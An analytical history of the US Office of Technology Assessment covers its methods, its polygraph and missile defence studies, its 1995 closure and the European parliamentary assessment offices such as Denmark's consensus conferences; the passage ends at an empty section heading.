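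Each full study had an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. The staff wanted a wide range of views, and the panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Members did not have to agree with one another or endorse the result. Blair reasoned that Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study if a consensus had been possible. Panel members represented particular interests and specialisms, whereas some European offices later recruited panels of ordinary citizens.

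Between two and six OTA staff usually did the research for a report. They hired contractors for some analyses and case studies, and held workshops with more outsiders to get recent information. Nearly 5,000 people a year came to the office as panellists or workshop participants. As many as a hundred reviewers might read a draft. Once the board approved a report, it went first to the committee that had asked for it. Every member of Congress then received a summary, and after that the public could buy the report. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1980*, the Government Printing Office sold more than 48,000 copies of OTA reports that year.

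A report normally ended with policy options. *Critical Connections*, for example, a study of communications technology that OTA staff later praised in *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), listed more than 50 options under five headings. To modernise the network, the government could get directly involved, or encourage companies with tax credits or changes to regulations. The study also matched options to three views of communication, as a commodity to buy and sell, a means to economic growth, or a basic service that society needs. Members of Congress could see which options went with the view they held, so the value judgement was explicit and left to elected politicians.

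### The polygraph study

In February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who had kept the president's appointees off the OTA's board, asked the OTA to review the evidence on polygraph tests, or lie detectors. Brooks chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton, joined him in the request. In March the Defense Department drafted rules for testing people with access to highly classified information, and President Reagan authorised agencies to require employees to take the test during leak investigations. Employees who refused could lose their security clearance.

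The committee wanted to know only whether the test was scientifically valid, so the OTA left out privacy, ethics, constitutional rights, and whether the test was useful in other ways, such as frightening people into confessing. This scope was much narrower than that of the assessments Daddario had described to Congress. It also made the work quicker, and the OTA published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) in November, nine months after the request. The report was formally a "technical memorandum" and not a full assessment, but it had an advisory panel. The members included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official, and the psychologists David Raskin, who defended the test, and David Lykken, one of its best-known critics.

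A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. No known bodily reaction occurs only when people lie, so the examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other questions, and infers from the difference whether the person is lying. According to the usual theory, the machine measures the fear of being caught.

Researchers had tested the polygraph in two ways. Some used real criminal cases, and had to decide afterwards who had been guilty based on confessions, court outcomes or the judgement of a panel. Others staged situations in a laboratory, mostly with college students. These researchers knew for certain who was lying, but the students had little to fear, which matters a good deal if the polygraph measures fear.

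Six earlier reviews had put the polygraph's average accuracy at between 64 and 98 per cent. The OTA team examined 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards and found that examiners had correctly identified between about 35 and 100 per cent of guilty people, depending on the study. The team declined to give a single figure for accuracy because the results depended on the examiner, the questions and the purpose of the test. In investigations of a specific crime, the test did better than chance but produced many errors. The team found only four studies relevant to screening employees or job applicants. All four had serious flaws, and none had tested the uses the administration was proposing.

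The team also made a mathematical argument against screening. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets, and that the test is right 99 per cent of the time. It will probably catch the leaker, but it will also pick out about ten of the 999 innocent employees, so ten of the eleven suspects are innocent. If the test is right only 90 per cent of the time, it wrongly picks out about 100 people. A test that is right 99 per cent of the time does much better in a criminal investigation. Among 100 suspects, half of them guilty, it picks out about 50 guilty people and an average of 0.5 innocent people. The OTA could therefore argue firmly against screening although the research was poor, because screening goes badly wrong even with a test far better than the evidence supported.

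The team added that threatening people who refuse the test might make the results less reliable, because the test depends on cooperation. The team also warned that spies could train themselves to pass.

In June 1988 Reagan signed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (U.S. Congress, 1988). The act stopped most private employers from testing job applicants, and from testing current employees without a reasonable suspicion of involvement in a theft or similar loss (*Legal Trends and the Lie Detector*, 1988). Cross (1989) estimated in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that the law ended 85 per cent of the tests then given in the United States.

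The Act exempted federal, state and local government, leaving them free to go on screening their own employees, even though Brooks had asked about federal testing and the administration's plans for federal screening had prompted much of the OTA's work. According to the CIA's internal memorandum *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), the agency already had exemptions in the bill, and negotiators could deal with any remaining concerns. The OTA's study probably helped the Act to pass, since its findings about screening apply to banks as much as to spy agencies. But the Act passed five years after the study, and Cross traces it to doubts about the test and to concern for employees' rights, which the OTA had deliberately not considered.

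### Social Security's computers

The OTA could also save the government money. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, planned to move its work onto a network of personal computers. The OTA had examined the agency's computing in 1986 and did so again in April 1994 in *The Social Security Administration's Decentralized Computer Strategy*.

The GAO's *Social Security Administration* (1994) reported in September that the agency planned to buy more than 90,000 personal computers, at a cost of billions of dollars, without first working out how they would help it handle a growing workload. Supporters of the OTA later credited its study with saving $368 million, about seventeen times the office's yearly budget.

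The OTA can't claim all the credit for that figure, because the GAO was criticising the same plan in the same year. An agency that postpones a purchase may also spend the money later. Still, this kind of study could pay for itself, because the agency was about to make a large purchase, Congress controlled the money, and a modest change to the plan would be worth more than the study cost.

### What the staff found in 1993

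In September 1992 John Gibbons, who had run the OTA since 1979, asked five staff members to review the office's policy analysis. Their report, dated May 1993, was for internal use and is unusually frank. The team asked the managers of the OTA's nine programmes to nominate reports that showed good policy analysis, and read two from each programme, 18 in all. A pair of reviewers took each report, interviewed its project director and gave it marks from 1 to 5. The team also consulted 17 current and former congressional staff, five former project directors and ten outside experts.

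Nearly everyone they consulted thought the OTA the best, or nearly the best, organisation doing this work. The team's own reading was less flattering:

| What the team looked for | Result in the 18 reports |
|---|---|
| Lapses of objectivity | Seven reports |
| Explicit or implied recommendations | Seven reports |
| Little or no analysis of the options | About eight reports |
| Average mark for describing the problem | 3.8 out of 5 |
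| Average mark for the options | 2.8 out of 5 |
| Average time to complete | 24 months |

Since the managers had chosen reports they were proud of, the office's ordinary output was presumably weaker.

Most of the lapses in objectivity were minor. One report was so one-sided that the team thought critics could fairly call it advocacy. In another, the analysts worked out how to carry out a policy without explaining why anyone should want it. The team heard no complaint that the OTA favoured either political party, although its reports on missile defence had drawn charges of bias. One outside expert complained that the options usually meant more federal intervention. Only three of the 18 reports included any options that would reduce the government's role.

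The team and four former congressional staff judged ten of the same reports, and each group found lapses in five. They agreed that two reports had lapses and that two did not, and they disagreed about the other six. If each group had picked its five reports at random, they would have agreed on about five of the ten, so they did slightly worse than chance. This suggests that the count of seven depends heavily on who did the counting, and it means that the OTA was relying for its reputation on a quality that its supporters couldn't consistently recognise.

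Many staff believed that the law prohibited recommendations. The team found no such ban in the Act, and could not find any rule against them from the board or a director. It judged the recommendations in three of the seven reports well supported by evidence. The rest seemed to reflect the staff's preferences, or came about because the analysts had offered only one general course of action. A former congressional staffer complained of "recommendations hidden under another name".

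Former project directors disagreed about how neutral the OTA's reports should be. One thought that no report could be too even-handed, because Congress already had plenty of advocates, while another wanted reports written to bring about change. Most of the congressional staff thought recommendations risky, but many accepted that the OTA should say so when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one option. That seems right, and the polygraph study came close to doing it. Its finding on screening left little doubt about what the evidence supported, although the team didn't tell Congress how to vote.

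The reports' most serious weakness was their treatment of options. Eleven reports listed between six and twenty options each and five listed more than twenty, but in about eight reports the analysts had hardly considered what the options would cost, whether they would work or what else they might cause. Only nine reports compared options. The section on options took up about 15 per cent of the pages, and the project directors admitted they spent much less effort on it than on describing the problem. Several said they had left the options late and had to rush in the last few weeks.

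When the team asked project directors how they had come up with the options, the most common answers were "brainstorming" by the staff and the project director "sitting and thinking", each used in about half the projects. Only a few directors mentioned scenarios or the advisory panel, though they might have named more methods if the team had shown them a list instead of asking an open question. Congressional staff were almost unanimous that a list of options without analysis was useless to them.

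A study took about two years, which is as long as a Congress lasts, so a committee could easily ask for a study in one Congress and receive it in the next. A second chapter of the review gives the average as 26 months, though the team said poor record-keeping made its figures uncertain. Some studies took more than three years. But *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months, and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took 15 months with only one person working on it. Both had experienced project directors who already knew something about the subject. A late report could still be useful, since the team found cases where reports had influenced laws passed as much as five years afterwards.

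Most congressional staff read only the summary of a report and looked things up in the rest. That was often hard, because some reports buried their findings and about half had no index.

The team gave OTA's management eleven options, including a managing editor, mentors for new project directors, and a panel of senior staff to advise the director when someone questioned a report's objectivity. It estimated how much staff time several of the options would take, which was more analysis than many OTA reports had given Congress on the options they presented.

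### The search for a standard method

People outside the Office had spent years trying to develop a more systematic method for technology assessment. In 1971 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, drew up a seven-step method for the White House science office. The analyst defines the task, describes the technology, states assumptions about how society will change, identifies the areas the technology might affect, estimates the effects, lists possible government actions, and then estimates the effects again with those actions in place. MITRE tried the method on five subjects, including car exhaust and sea farming. Between 1971 and 1977 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic research, funded 43 technology assessments and 23 related studies, some of them about method.

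No standard method came of this. By 1994 Blair could report a consensus that nobody could reduce technology assessment to a formula. MITRE's steps are sensible, but they list what to consider and include no methods for finding it out. The step of estimating effects, for example, took different techniques in different assessments. For the polygraph, it meant judging the quality of 24 conflicting studies. For *Ownership of Human Tissues and Cells*, which the 1993 team also read, it meant asking whether existing law could settle who owns a patient's cells. For Social Security, it meant asking how clerks would use their computers.

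Often the knowledge needed to judge an option did not exist, so a better procedure would not have helped much. Eight of the 18 reports suggested creating a new government institution, so the team looked for research on whether reorganising public bodies works, and found very little. It also wanted to commission a guide to the evidence on another common option, more money for research, but did not have the budget.

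But some of the problem was the OTA's own doing. Its nine programmes worked separately, and many staff assumed that everyone else worked the way they did. A former project director said the office gave people no incentive to plan or review work across programmes, and strong reasons not to. New project directors felt lost. The team thought that a template for all studies would be "rightly laughed out of the agency", and Blair would presumably have agreed. Yet the OTA could have set a minimum standard without a common method, for example that every option in a report must come with a rough cost, some evidence that it would work and an account of who would gain and lose. Ten of the 18 reports already contained some analysis of this sort, so it was clearly possible.

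### Artificial intelligence

The 1993 team divided its sample into 13 reports about an existing problem and five about the implications of a technology. The reports about problems got better marks, 4.1 against 3.1 for describing the situation and 3 against 2.3 for the options. The team admitted that five reports were too few to prove much, but suggested that analysts find existing problems easier to grasp than future ones. If so, the OTA was weaker at the job named in the Act, giving Congress early indications of a technology's effects.

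The OTA's main study of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, the 1985 report *Information Technology R&D*, fits this pattern. It included AI as one of four case studies, alongside computer architecture, software engineering and fibre optics. The report was mainly about research policy: whether the United States was doing enough research, how Japan and other countries were competing, and whether universities could train enough people. These were reasonable questions for a Congress that was funding much of the research, but they now look like concerns of that period. Japan's ambitious computing programme ended in 1992 well short of its aims. The commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, collapsed within a few years of the report. Today's AI systems grew out of neural networks, which learn from examples and which few researchers were working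 on in 1985. Because the report focused on research policy, it also gave Congress little help in deciding what to do if the research succeeded.

The OTA did better with automation that companies were already buying. In 1984 it assessed robots and computer-controlled machinery in factories and concluded that they were unlikely to cause much national unemployment in the near term, but could make things worse in regions that depended on metalworking. National unemployment did fall for the rest of the decade. The RAND panel of 1964 had expected automation to put very large numbers of people out of work, but it was guessing about machines that mostly did not exist yet.

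## Why did Congress close the Office of Technology Assessment?

Congress closed the OTA in 1995 because the new Republican leadership wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending, and the OTA was the easiest agency to cut. Most members had never used it, and no step in passing a law depended on its reports. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, mostly because of its work on missile defence. Its supporters came closer to saving it than most accounts suggest, since a majority of the House voted to keep a smaller version.

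### Senator Kennedy and the staff

Emilio Daddario, who had left Congress in 1970, became the OTA's first director. Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired its board for the first two years and again from 1977, and several board members placed their own aides on the staff. In May 1977 Daddario abruptly resigned. A week later a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation", and newspapers reported that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out to make room for a long-time aide. According to The New Atlantis, both men denied this, but the story confirmed what many conservatives already believed about the office.

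Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware with a doctorate in chemistry, took over the OTA on the understanding that he would control hiring and firing. He stopped board members from placing their aides in the office, although by his account one senator threatened to halve its budget if he did. Peterson then tried to give the OTA an agenda of its own. His staff asked more than 5,000 outsiders for suggestions and drew up a list of long-term subjects such as water, food and disease prevention. This was close to what the founders had wanted, and the advisory council was delighted. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the board, was furious that the list included population growth and mentioned contraception.

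Peterson resigned early in 1979, partly to end the quarrel and partly because he had long wanted to run the Audubon Society, a conservation group. Like Hatch, Peterson's deputy had doubts, and later said that Peterson's environmental convictions had got in the way of objective analysis.

John Gibbons, the physicist who succeeded him, ran the office until 1993 and was much more cautious. He kept it out of party quarrels, and it mostly studied what committees requested. This helped its reputation. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* quotes a 1991 finding by two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, that members of both parties considered the OTA "highly credible", largely because it avoided taking firm stands.

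### The missile defence reports

The main exception was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan, announced in March 1983, for a shield against Soviet missiles. In April 1984 the OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became secretary of defense. Carter examined whether lasers and similar weapons in space could shoot down missiles in flight. He concluded that the chance of such a defence working as advertised was too remote for the public to expect it or the government to base policy on it.

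Carter had written the paper without an advisory panel, and the OTA had not consulted the interested parties as it did for a full assessment. The Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons asked three analysts to review it. They praised it and advised him to keep it in print, which he did.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a critique the same year, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. Heritage accused at least one division of the OTA of caring more about discrediting the missile shield than about balanced analysis. It said that Carter had disclosed highly sensitive information, that experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory doubted his technical accuracy, and that Gibbons's three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. But it considered the OTA's quality controls overall as careful as those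 of Congress's other agencies. It was most worried about papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

That last complaint was fair. The OTA's claim to neutrality depended on its procedures, and it had skipped most of them when it studied its most divisive subject. A panel might not have changed Carter's conclusion, but it would have given supporters of the shield a chance to object before publication.

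The OTA followed its usual procedures for a full report in 1985. That report was more balanced but still gave supporters of the shield little hope. One supporter, General Daniel Graham, resigned from the office's advisory committee during its work on missile defence and accused Gibbons of leaking to the press. A third report came out in 1988 and ran to about 900 pages in its classified version. It concluded that the system could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles, and Democrats used it to argue for scaling the programme back. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called the OTA's work on missile defence "both pernicious and distorted".

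The government ended the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993 without having deployed a missile shield, so the OTA was right about the technology. The OTA's work also influenced the decision, which was rare for its reports. Both successes made the office enemies, some of whom were running Congress in 1995.

### The votes of 1995

By then the OTA looked more Democratic than before. In 1993 Gibbons had become President Clinton's science adviser and had taken several senior OTA staff with him to the White House. A handful of conservatives tried and failed to end the office's funding that year. In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to cut spending on Congress itself. Senate Republicans agreed as a group to abolish the OTA. The new House never formally appointed its six members of the OTA's board, so only senators oversaw the office for its last nine months.

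In June 1995 Ron Packard, a California Republican, brought the House a spending bill for Congress and its agencies that gave the OTA nothing. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed putting back $18.6 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former businessman, then offered a compromise that would cut the OTA's budget to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. The votes went as follows:

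| Date | Where | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House | Adopt Houghton's compromise in place of Fazio's proposal | Yes, 228–201 |
| 21 June | House | Add the compromise to the bill | No, 213–214 |
| 22 June | House | The same question again | Yes, 220–204 |
| 20 July | Senate | Set aside an amendment to keep the OTA | Yes, 54–45 |
| 27 July | Committee of both houses | Close the OTA | Agreed |

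The House voted twice on the same question because of a dispute over whether the first vote had closed too early. Two Democrats, Thomas Foglietta and Earl Hilliard, were in the chamber trying to vote when the chair announced the result, and their two votes together would have reversed it. According to Foglietta in the Congressional Record (1995), the Washington Post timed the vote and found that it ended 15 seconds before the 17 minutes were up. Many Republicans then left for a fundraising event in New York. After loud protests, the Republican leaders agreed the next morning to cancel the result, and the compromise passed with 16 votes to spare.

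Accounts of the closure disagree about whether the House passed the amendment. The Congressional Research Service's history states that it "was not passed", but also quotes a Senate committee's complaint that the House had adopted it. The official transcript, the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), shows that the House agreed to the amendment on 22 June. The mistake probably comes from the first vote, which was cancelled, or from the final law, which didn't include the amendment.

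The Senate committee opposed the compromise because it thought the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would harm the Congressional Research Service. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, therefore proposed a smaller OTA, paid for partly by cutting a further $7 million from the GAO. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican in charge of the Senate's version of the bill, moved to set the proposal aside. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, supported Mack and called the OTA "a luxury", according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report by COSSA, an association of social scientists. Mack's motion passed, but it would have failed if five senators had changed sides.

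A committee of members from both houses then had to reconcile the two bills. Such committees usually look for a middle course, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. But Packard had opposed the compromise and had already promised to fight for closure in the committee, and on 27 July the committee abandoned the House's position altogether. The final bill set aside about $6.1 million (Congressional Record 1995) for severance pay and an orderly shutdown, though the Congressional Research Service counts only $3.6 million. The OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law but has no funding.

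### Gingrich and the "middleman"

Newt Gingrich, the Georgia Republican who became Speaker of the House in 1995, was an unlikely person to close an agency that studied the effects of technology. He was a friend and admirer of the futurist Alvin Toffler, wrote the foreword to one of Toffler's books, and had belonged to the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future. He called his new House the "cyber" Congress, and the bill that closed the OTA gave the Library of Congress more money to put its collections online.

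Packard nevertheless told the House that Speaker Gingrich "very strongly" opposed Houghton's compromise. Gingrich thought members should talk to scientists directly and considered the OTA an unnecessary middleman. His spokesman repeated the argument in 2004, asking, "Why would you put a filter between you and a scientist?"

Congress had created the OTA partly because committees were taking advice from the scientists who would spend the money they approved. A member who telephones a scientist also needs to know which one to call, and whether others in the field disagree. When Hatch was deciding his position on embryonic stem cell research in 2001, he relied on a paediatrician and a cancer researcher he already knew at the University of Utah. Their advice may have been excellent, but he had no easy way to judge it.

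### Duplication, cost and delay

Packard's official reason was that the OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service and the GAO. Their work did overlap somewhat, and the OTA and the GAO had both examined Social Security's computers in 1994. Democrats had also complained of duplication in 1979. But Congress did not give the two agencies the means to do the work they were supposed to take over. The bill froze the Congressional Research Service's budget, and Mack told the Senate that the GAO's staff would fall to 3,865, a quarter fewer than in 1993. The GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002, a seven-year gap that would not have occurred if it had already been doing the OTA's job.

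Mack used "duplication" more loosely, to mean that Congress could get the same information from people outside government. He also pointed out that the OTA had never studied the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress had cancelled in 1993, although it was among the most important scientific questions before Congress in years. Hollings replied in the Congressional Record (1995) that the committee chairmen favoured the collider and did not want a study. His reply reasonably defended the staff but reflected badly on the office. The OTA's board or director could still have ordered a study without the chairmen, although a director had good reason not to try after Peterson's experience.

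The cost argument for closing the OTA was weak. Its budget of about $21 million was roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself, and about one dollar in every 70,000 of federal spending. The House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, so the House could have paid for the whole OTA without breaking the limit.

The closure mattered more as a symbol, though, than for the money it saved. Packard was also abolishing a printing committee, a warehouse and the subsidies for the House barber shop and beauty shop, and closing a whole agency made a better headline. But newspapers mostly portrayed the closure as short-sighted, or as the end of one more congressional perk, like cheap haircuts.

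The complaint that the OTA was too slow had more merit. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee in 1995, said the agency had no feel for the "legislative rhythm", and the OTA's own staff had found that its studies took two years on average. Julie Gorte, a former OTA staff member, answered that it dealt with "termites in the basement", meaning slow-building problems, and not with wolves at the door. She was right about some subjects, but a committee can't use a report that arrives after it has voted. Still, Congress went on commissioning studies from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, which often took longer. Fazio had also invited the new majority to reform the OTA instead of closing it, and the leadership wasn't interested. If slow reports had been its main objection, it would probably have asked for faster ones first.

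### Was the closure revenge?

Republicans rarely gave bias as a reason in public, but The New Atlantis reports that many leading members and staff thought the OTA too liberal to keep funding. Former employees told the magazine that the OTA's staff was 80 to 90 per cent Democratic, and one said that when analysts disliked an idea, they found every technical reason against it. The office's 1993 internal review found that its reports usually proposed more federal intervention. The suspicion of bias therefore had some basis, even if the missile defence reports were the wrong evidence for it.

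Resentment helps explain the leaders' determination, but it explains the votes less well. Houghton and Henry Hyde, an Illinois conservative, both spoke up for the OTA, and enough Republicans joined them to pass the compromise against the Speaker's wishes. In the Senate, a Democrat helped to end the OTA. The dispute over missile defence had peaked in the 1980s, and the many Republicans who entered the House in 1995 had taken no part in it. Most of them had barely heard of the OTA.

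### Few enemies and few users

Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who wrote a 1996 book about the OTA, noted that it had a less formal role in making policy than Congress's other agencies. Cato Unbound builds on this to argue that Gibbons's neutrality left the office with few enemies but nobody who would fight for it, and suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's backing.

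In June 1995, minutes after voting to keep the OTA, the House turned to a proposal to give the Congressional Budget Office another $1.1 million. A law passed that spring let members object to any bill that would cost state and local governments more than $50 million, and the Budget Office had to supply the estimates. William Clinger, the Pennsylvania Republican who proposed the increase, warned that the law would lose its credibility without accurate figures. Fazio opposed him only because the money would come from an archive of American folklore, and he thought the Budget Office needed at least $2.5 million more. Republicans who wanted to shrink Congress and Democrats who didn't both supported expanding the Budget Office because members needed its estimates to use a rule they had just written. They had no similar need for OTA reports.

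The claim that partisanship would have saved the OTA is much less convincing. The office worked for 23 years under boards drawn equally from both parties, and control of the Senate changed three times in that time. An OTA allied with the Democrats would have been an even more obvious target in 1995, and one allied with the Republicans would have had trouble getting money from the Democratic House of the 1980s.

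Cato Unbound also goes too far in suggesting that the OTA had no constituency, since 220 representatives and 45 senators voted to keep some version of it. But these supporters were not very committed. Both rescue plans took money from larger agencies, which gave opponents an easy objection. Packard warned that Houghton's plan would stop the Library of Congress from cataloguing a quarter of its new holdings, and Mack complained on behalf of the GAO. When the conference committee dropped the compromise, the House majority that had voted for it could only accept or reject the whole bill.

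Erica Goldman makes a related argument in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), written as members of both parties prepared a bill to revive the office. She argues that the OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. It had earned a reputation for accuracy and fairness, but it had never become relevant to most of the people who voted on its budget.

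The OTA always had more requests than it could take on, but nearly all of them came from committee chairmen. New members saw only summaries of reports that other people had wanted. If "lack of demand" means lack of demand from members like these, Goldman's explanation fits the evidence better than any of the others. It is still partly a guess, because nobody seems to have checked whether members who had used the OTA were more likely to vote for it. If she is right, a revived office should take questions from junior members. That would win it more supporters, but it would also mean more requests for quick answers and fewer two-year studies.

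Goldman's and Bimber's accounts are compatible, and together they explain why the OTA was vulnerable. The Republicans' promise to cut Congress explains why it closed in 1995. If the Democrats had kept control of Congress in the 1994 election, the OTA would probably have survived for some years with the same weaknesses.

### What replaced it

The House committee that proposed the closure had suggested that other agencies, the National Academies and universities could fill any gap. Congress commissioned more studies from the Academies at first, but the number soon returned to its earlier level. The Academies also usually ask a panel of eminent scientists to agree on a recommendation, which the OTA did not ask of its panels. When letters containing anthrax reached Congress in 2001, members looked for the OTA's reports on weapons of mass destruction, which were eight years old.

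In 2001 Congress gave the GAO up to $500,000 to try a technology assessment. The GAO published one in November 2002 on using fingerprints and similar measurements for border control, and another in May 2004 on protecting computer networks. Both explained the problem well, but an outside review found the border report of little use to Congress, and the recommendations on computer security were thin. The OTA's staff had found much the same faults in their own work, so the faults may stem more from the difficulty of analysing options than from which agency does the work.

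Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, tried in 2004 to give the GAO $30 million for a permanent technology assessment centre. The House rejected the idea 252 to 115, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). That year a Senate committee also told the GAO to do assessments only if the leaders of both houses supported them, a stricter rule than the OTA had ever faced. The GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, slightly less than one a year, compared with about 24 full assessments a year at the OTA.

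In 2019, at Congress's direction, the GAO set up a larger science and technology team, with 49 staff at the start and plans for as many as 140, about the size of the OTA's permanent staff. The House voted $6 million that year to restart the OTA, but the final law left the money out. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office. It didn't evaluate reviving the OTA, because for nearly 25 years Congress had chosen not to do so.

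The closure's effect on Congress is hard to measure because the influence of good advice is rarely visible, but one indicator is whom committees invite to testify. A study of congressional hearings found that the committees that had relied on the OTA later drew fewer experts from research organisations. By Gingrich's argument, members should have turned to researchers more often once the middleman was gone. A likely explanation for the drop is that OTA staff had been telling committees which researchers to invite and what to ask them.

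Cuts to House committee staff could also explain the finding, because staff choose witnesses too and the House cut their numbers by a third in the same year. Comparing committees that had used the OTA heavily with those that hadn't partly addresses this problem, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Congress was also losing expertise for longer-term reasons. Committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell by 63 per cent between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015.

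## What did European assessment offices do differently?

Between 1983 and 1990, five European countries and the European Parliament set up offices loosely modelled on the OTA. The French put members of parliament in charge of the studies, the British wrote four-page briefings, and the Danes asked panels of ordinary citizens for their judgement. The Dutch tried to influence technologies while companies were still designing them. Five of the six offices survive, but the Danish one, whose method other countries copied most, lost its state funding.

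### Six offices

All six were much smaller than the OTA. EPTA, the network of Europe's parliamentary assessment offices, distinguishes three arrangements: a permanent committee of members, a unit inside the parliament's administration, and an independent institute that advises parliament. France has a committee, Britain has a unit, and Denmark and the Netherlands chose institutes. The German office is a hybrid, since a research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract for a committee of the Bundestag.

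| Office | Who chooses the topics | Who does the work | Usual product | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (1983) | Leaders and committees of both houses | Members of both houses, with staff | Reports, often taking a year or more; four-page notes since 2018 | Parliament |
| Denmark (1986) | The office's own board | Staff, experts and lay panels | Conference reports, within a year | The state, until 2012 |
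| Netherlands (1986) | The institute's own board | Staff researchers | Reports, briefings and public debates | The science ministry |
| European Parliament (1987) | A panel of members | Mostly outside contractors | Commissioned studies | Parliament |
| Britain (1989) | A board of members and outside scientists | A small staff and visiting doctoral students | Four-page briefings, within a few months | Parliament, after early private donations |
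| Germany (1990) | The research committee | The Karlsruhe institute | Reports, taking up to about two years | Parliament |

In France a deputy or senator holds the hearings and signs the report, so every report has an author who can defend it in the chamber. But the conclusions are also a politician's, which the OTA would never have allowed. The British briefings are quicker than the OTA's reports were, but four pages leave little room to analyse options. German reports take about as long as the OTA's did, and the German office has lasted more than 35 years, so slow reports alone can't be enough to close an office.

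### The consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology developed the *consensus conference*, in which a panel of lay citizens questions experts about a technology and writes a public report on it. According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, more than 20 of these conferences took place between 1987 and 2011.

The fullest description is in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove 2010). Richard Sclove advocates the method and helped bring it to the United States. The Board began by choosing a topic that parliament would soon have to deal with. The topic had to be broader than the toxicity of one chemical and narrower than a national environmental strategy. A steering committee oversaw the process. It typically included a scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, somebody from a public interest group and one of the Board's staff.

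The Board then advertised in newspapers or wrote to about 2,000 people picked at random. Between 100 and 200 usually replied, with a page about themselves and why they wanted to take part. The Board chose about 15 of them who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the subject.

The panel met for two preparatory weekends. At the first, members discussed a background paper and began to write questions. The Board used the questions to choose the experts, who included ethicists and people from unions, companies and environmental groups. At the second, the panel read more and refined the questions. The experts then prepared short answers in plain language.

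The conference lasted four days, usually in the parliament building, with journalists, members of parliament and the public in the audience. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes. On the second, the panel cross-examined them in public and then sent them away. The panel spent the rest of that day and all of the third writing a report of 15 to 30 pages, including any points on which panel members still disagreed. On the last day, the experts could correct only factual mistakes, and the panel presented the report to the press.

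A typical conference took less than a year and cost about $290,000, compared with Sclove's figure of $700,000 to $1.4 million for an OTA study. This comparison makes conferences look cheaper than they are, because a lay panel does no research and relies on studies that somebody else has already paid for.

Sclove also writes that participants "do not self-select", which is hard to reconcile with the Board's recruitment, since at most about one in ten of the people it wrote to replied. Fifteen people are also a very small sample. If 40 per cent of Danes held some view and the Board had drawn its panels purely by lot, that view would still have had a majority on about one panel in five. A conference could show what 15 Danes concluded after hearing the evidence, but other Danes might have concluded something else.

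### The genome conference of 1989

In 1989 a panel of 15 considered the plan to map all human genes. The OTA had published a report on the same subject a year earlier, so Sclove could compare the panel's work with the OTA's.

The Danish panel began with its social concerns. It recalled the "frightening" eugenic programmes of the 1930s (Denmark had passed a sterilisation law of its own in 1929) and worried that testing fetuses ever earlier would lead people to expect perfection. Fourteen of the 15 members wanted a law that would, in most circumstances, ban screening fetuses for conditions such as colour blindness or left-handedness. The panel supported basic research in genetics, but also wanted more research on how genes and environment interact and on the social consequences of science. It pointed out that many proven ways of protecting health needed no new technology.

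The OTA's report treated how to divide money between genome research and other biology as "the core issue". It covered social and ethical questions in one chapter, which took up 11 of its 218 pages. Sclove found nothing of substance from that chapter in the summary, the only part most members of Congress would read. The OTA said only one thing about what counts as normal, which was that the idea would always vary with culture.

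The Danish report is the better guide to what people feared, but it was less useful for judging how likely those fears were to come true. Colour blindness usually comes from a fault in a single gene, so a test for it is easy to imagine. Left-handedness depends on many genes with small effects, and there is still no useful prenatal test for it. American officials came to the ethical questions differently, through the government's genome project, which from 1990 set aside at least 3 per cent of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social issues.

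The Danish parliament later restricted the use of genetic tests in hiring and insurance, and Sclove gives some of the credit to the conferences of the late 1980s. But the employment law did not pass until 1996, and Belgium and Austria had introduced their own restrictions in the early 1990s, so Denmark might well have done the same without the conferences.

There is a stronger case that the first conference, in 1987, had influence. It dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture when the government was about to start a biotechnology research programme. Parliament afterwards left genetically modified animals out of the programme. As with the Swedish study of nuclear power, the advice concerned a decision that politicians were already making.

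### How much influence did the conferences have?

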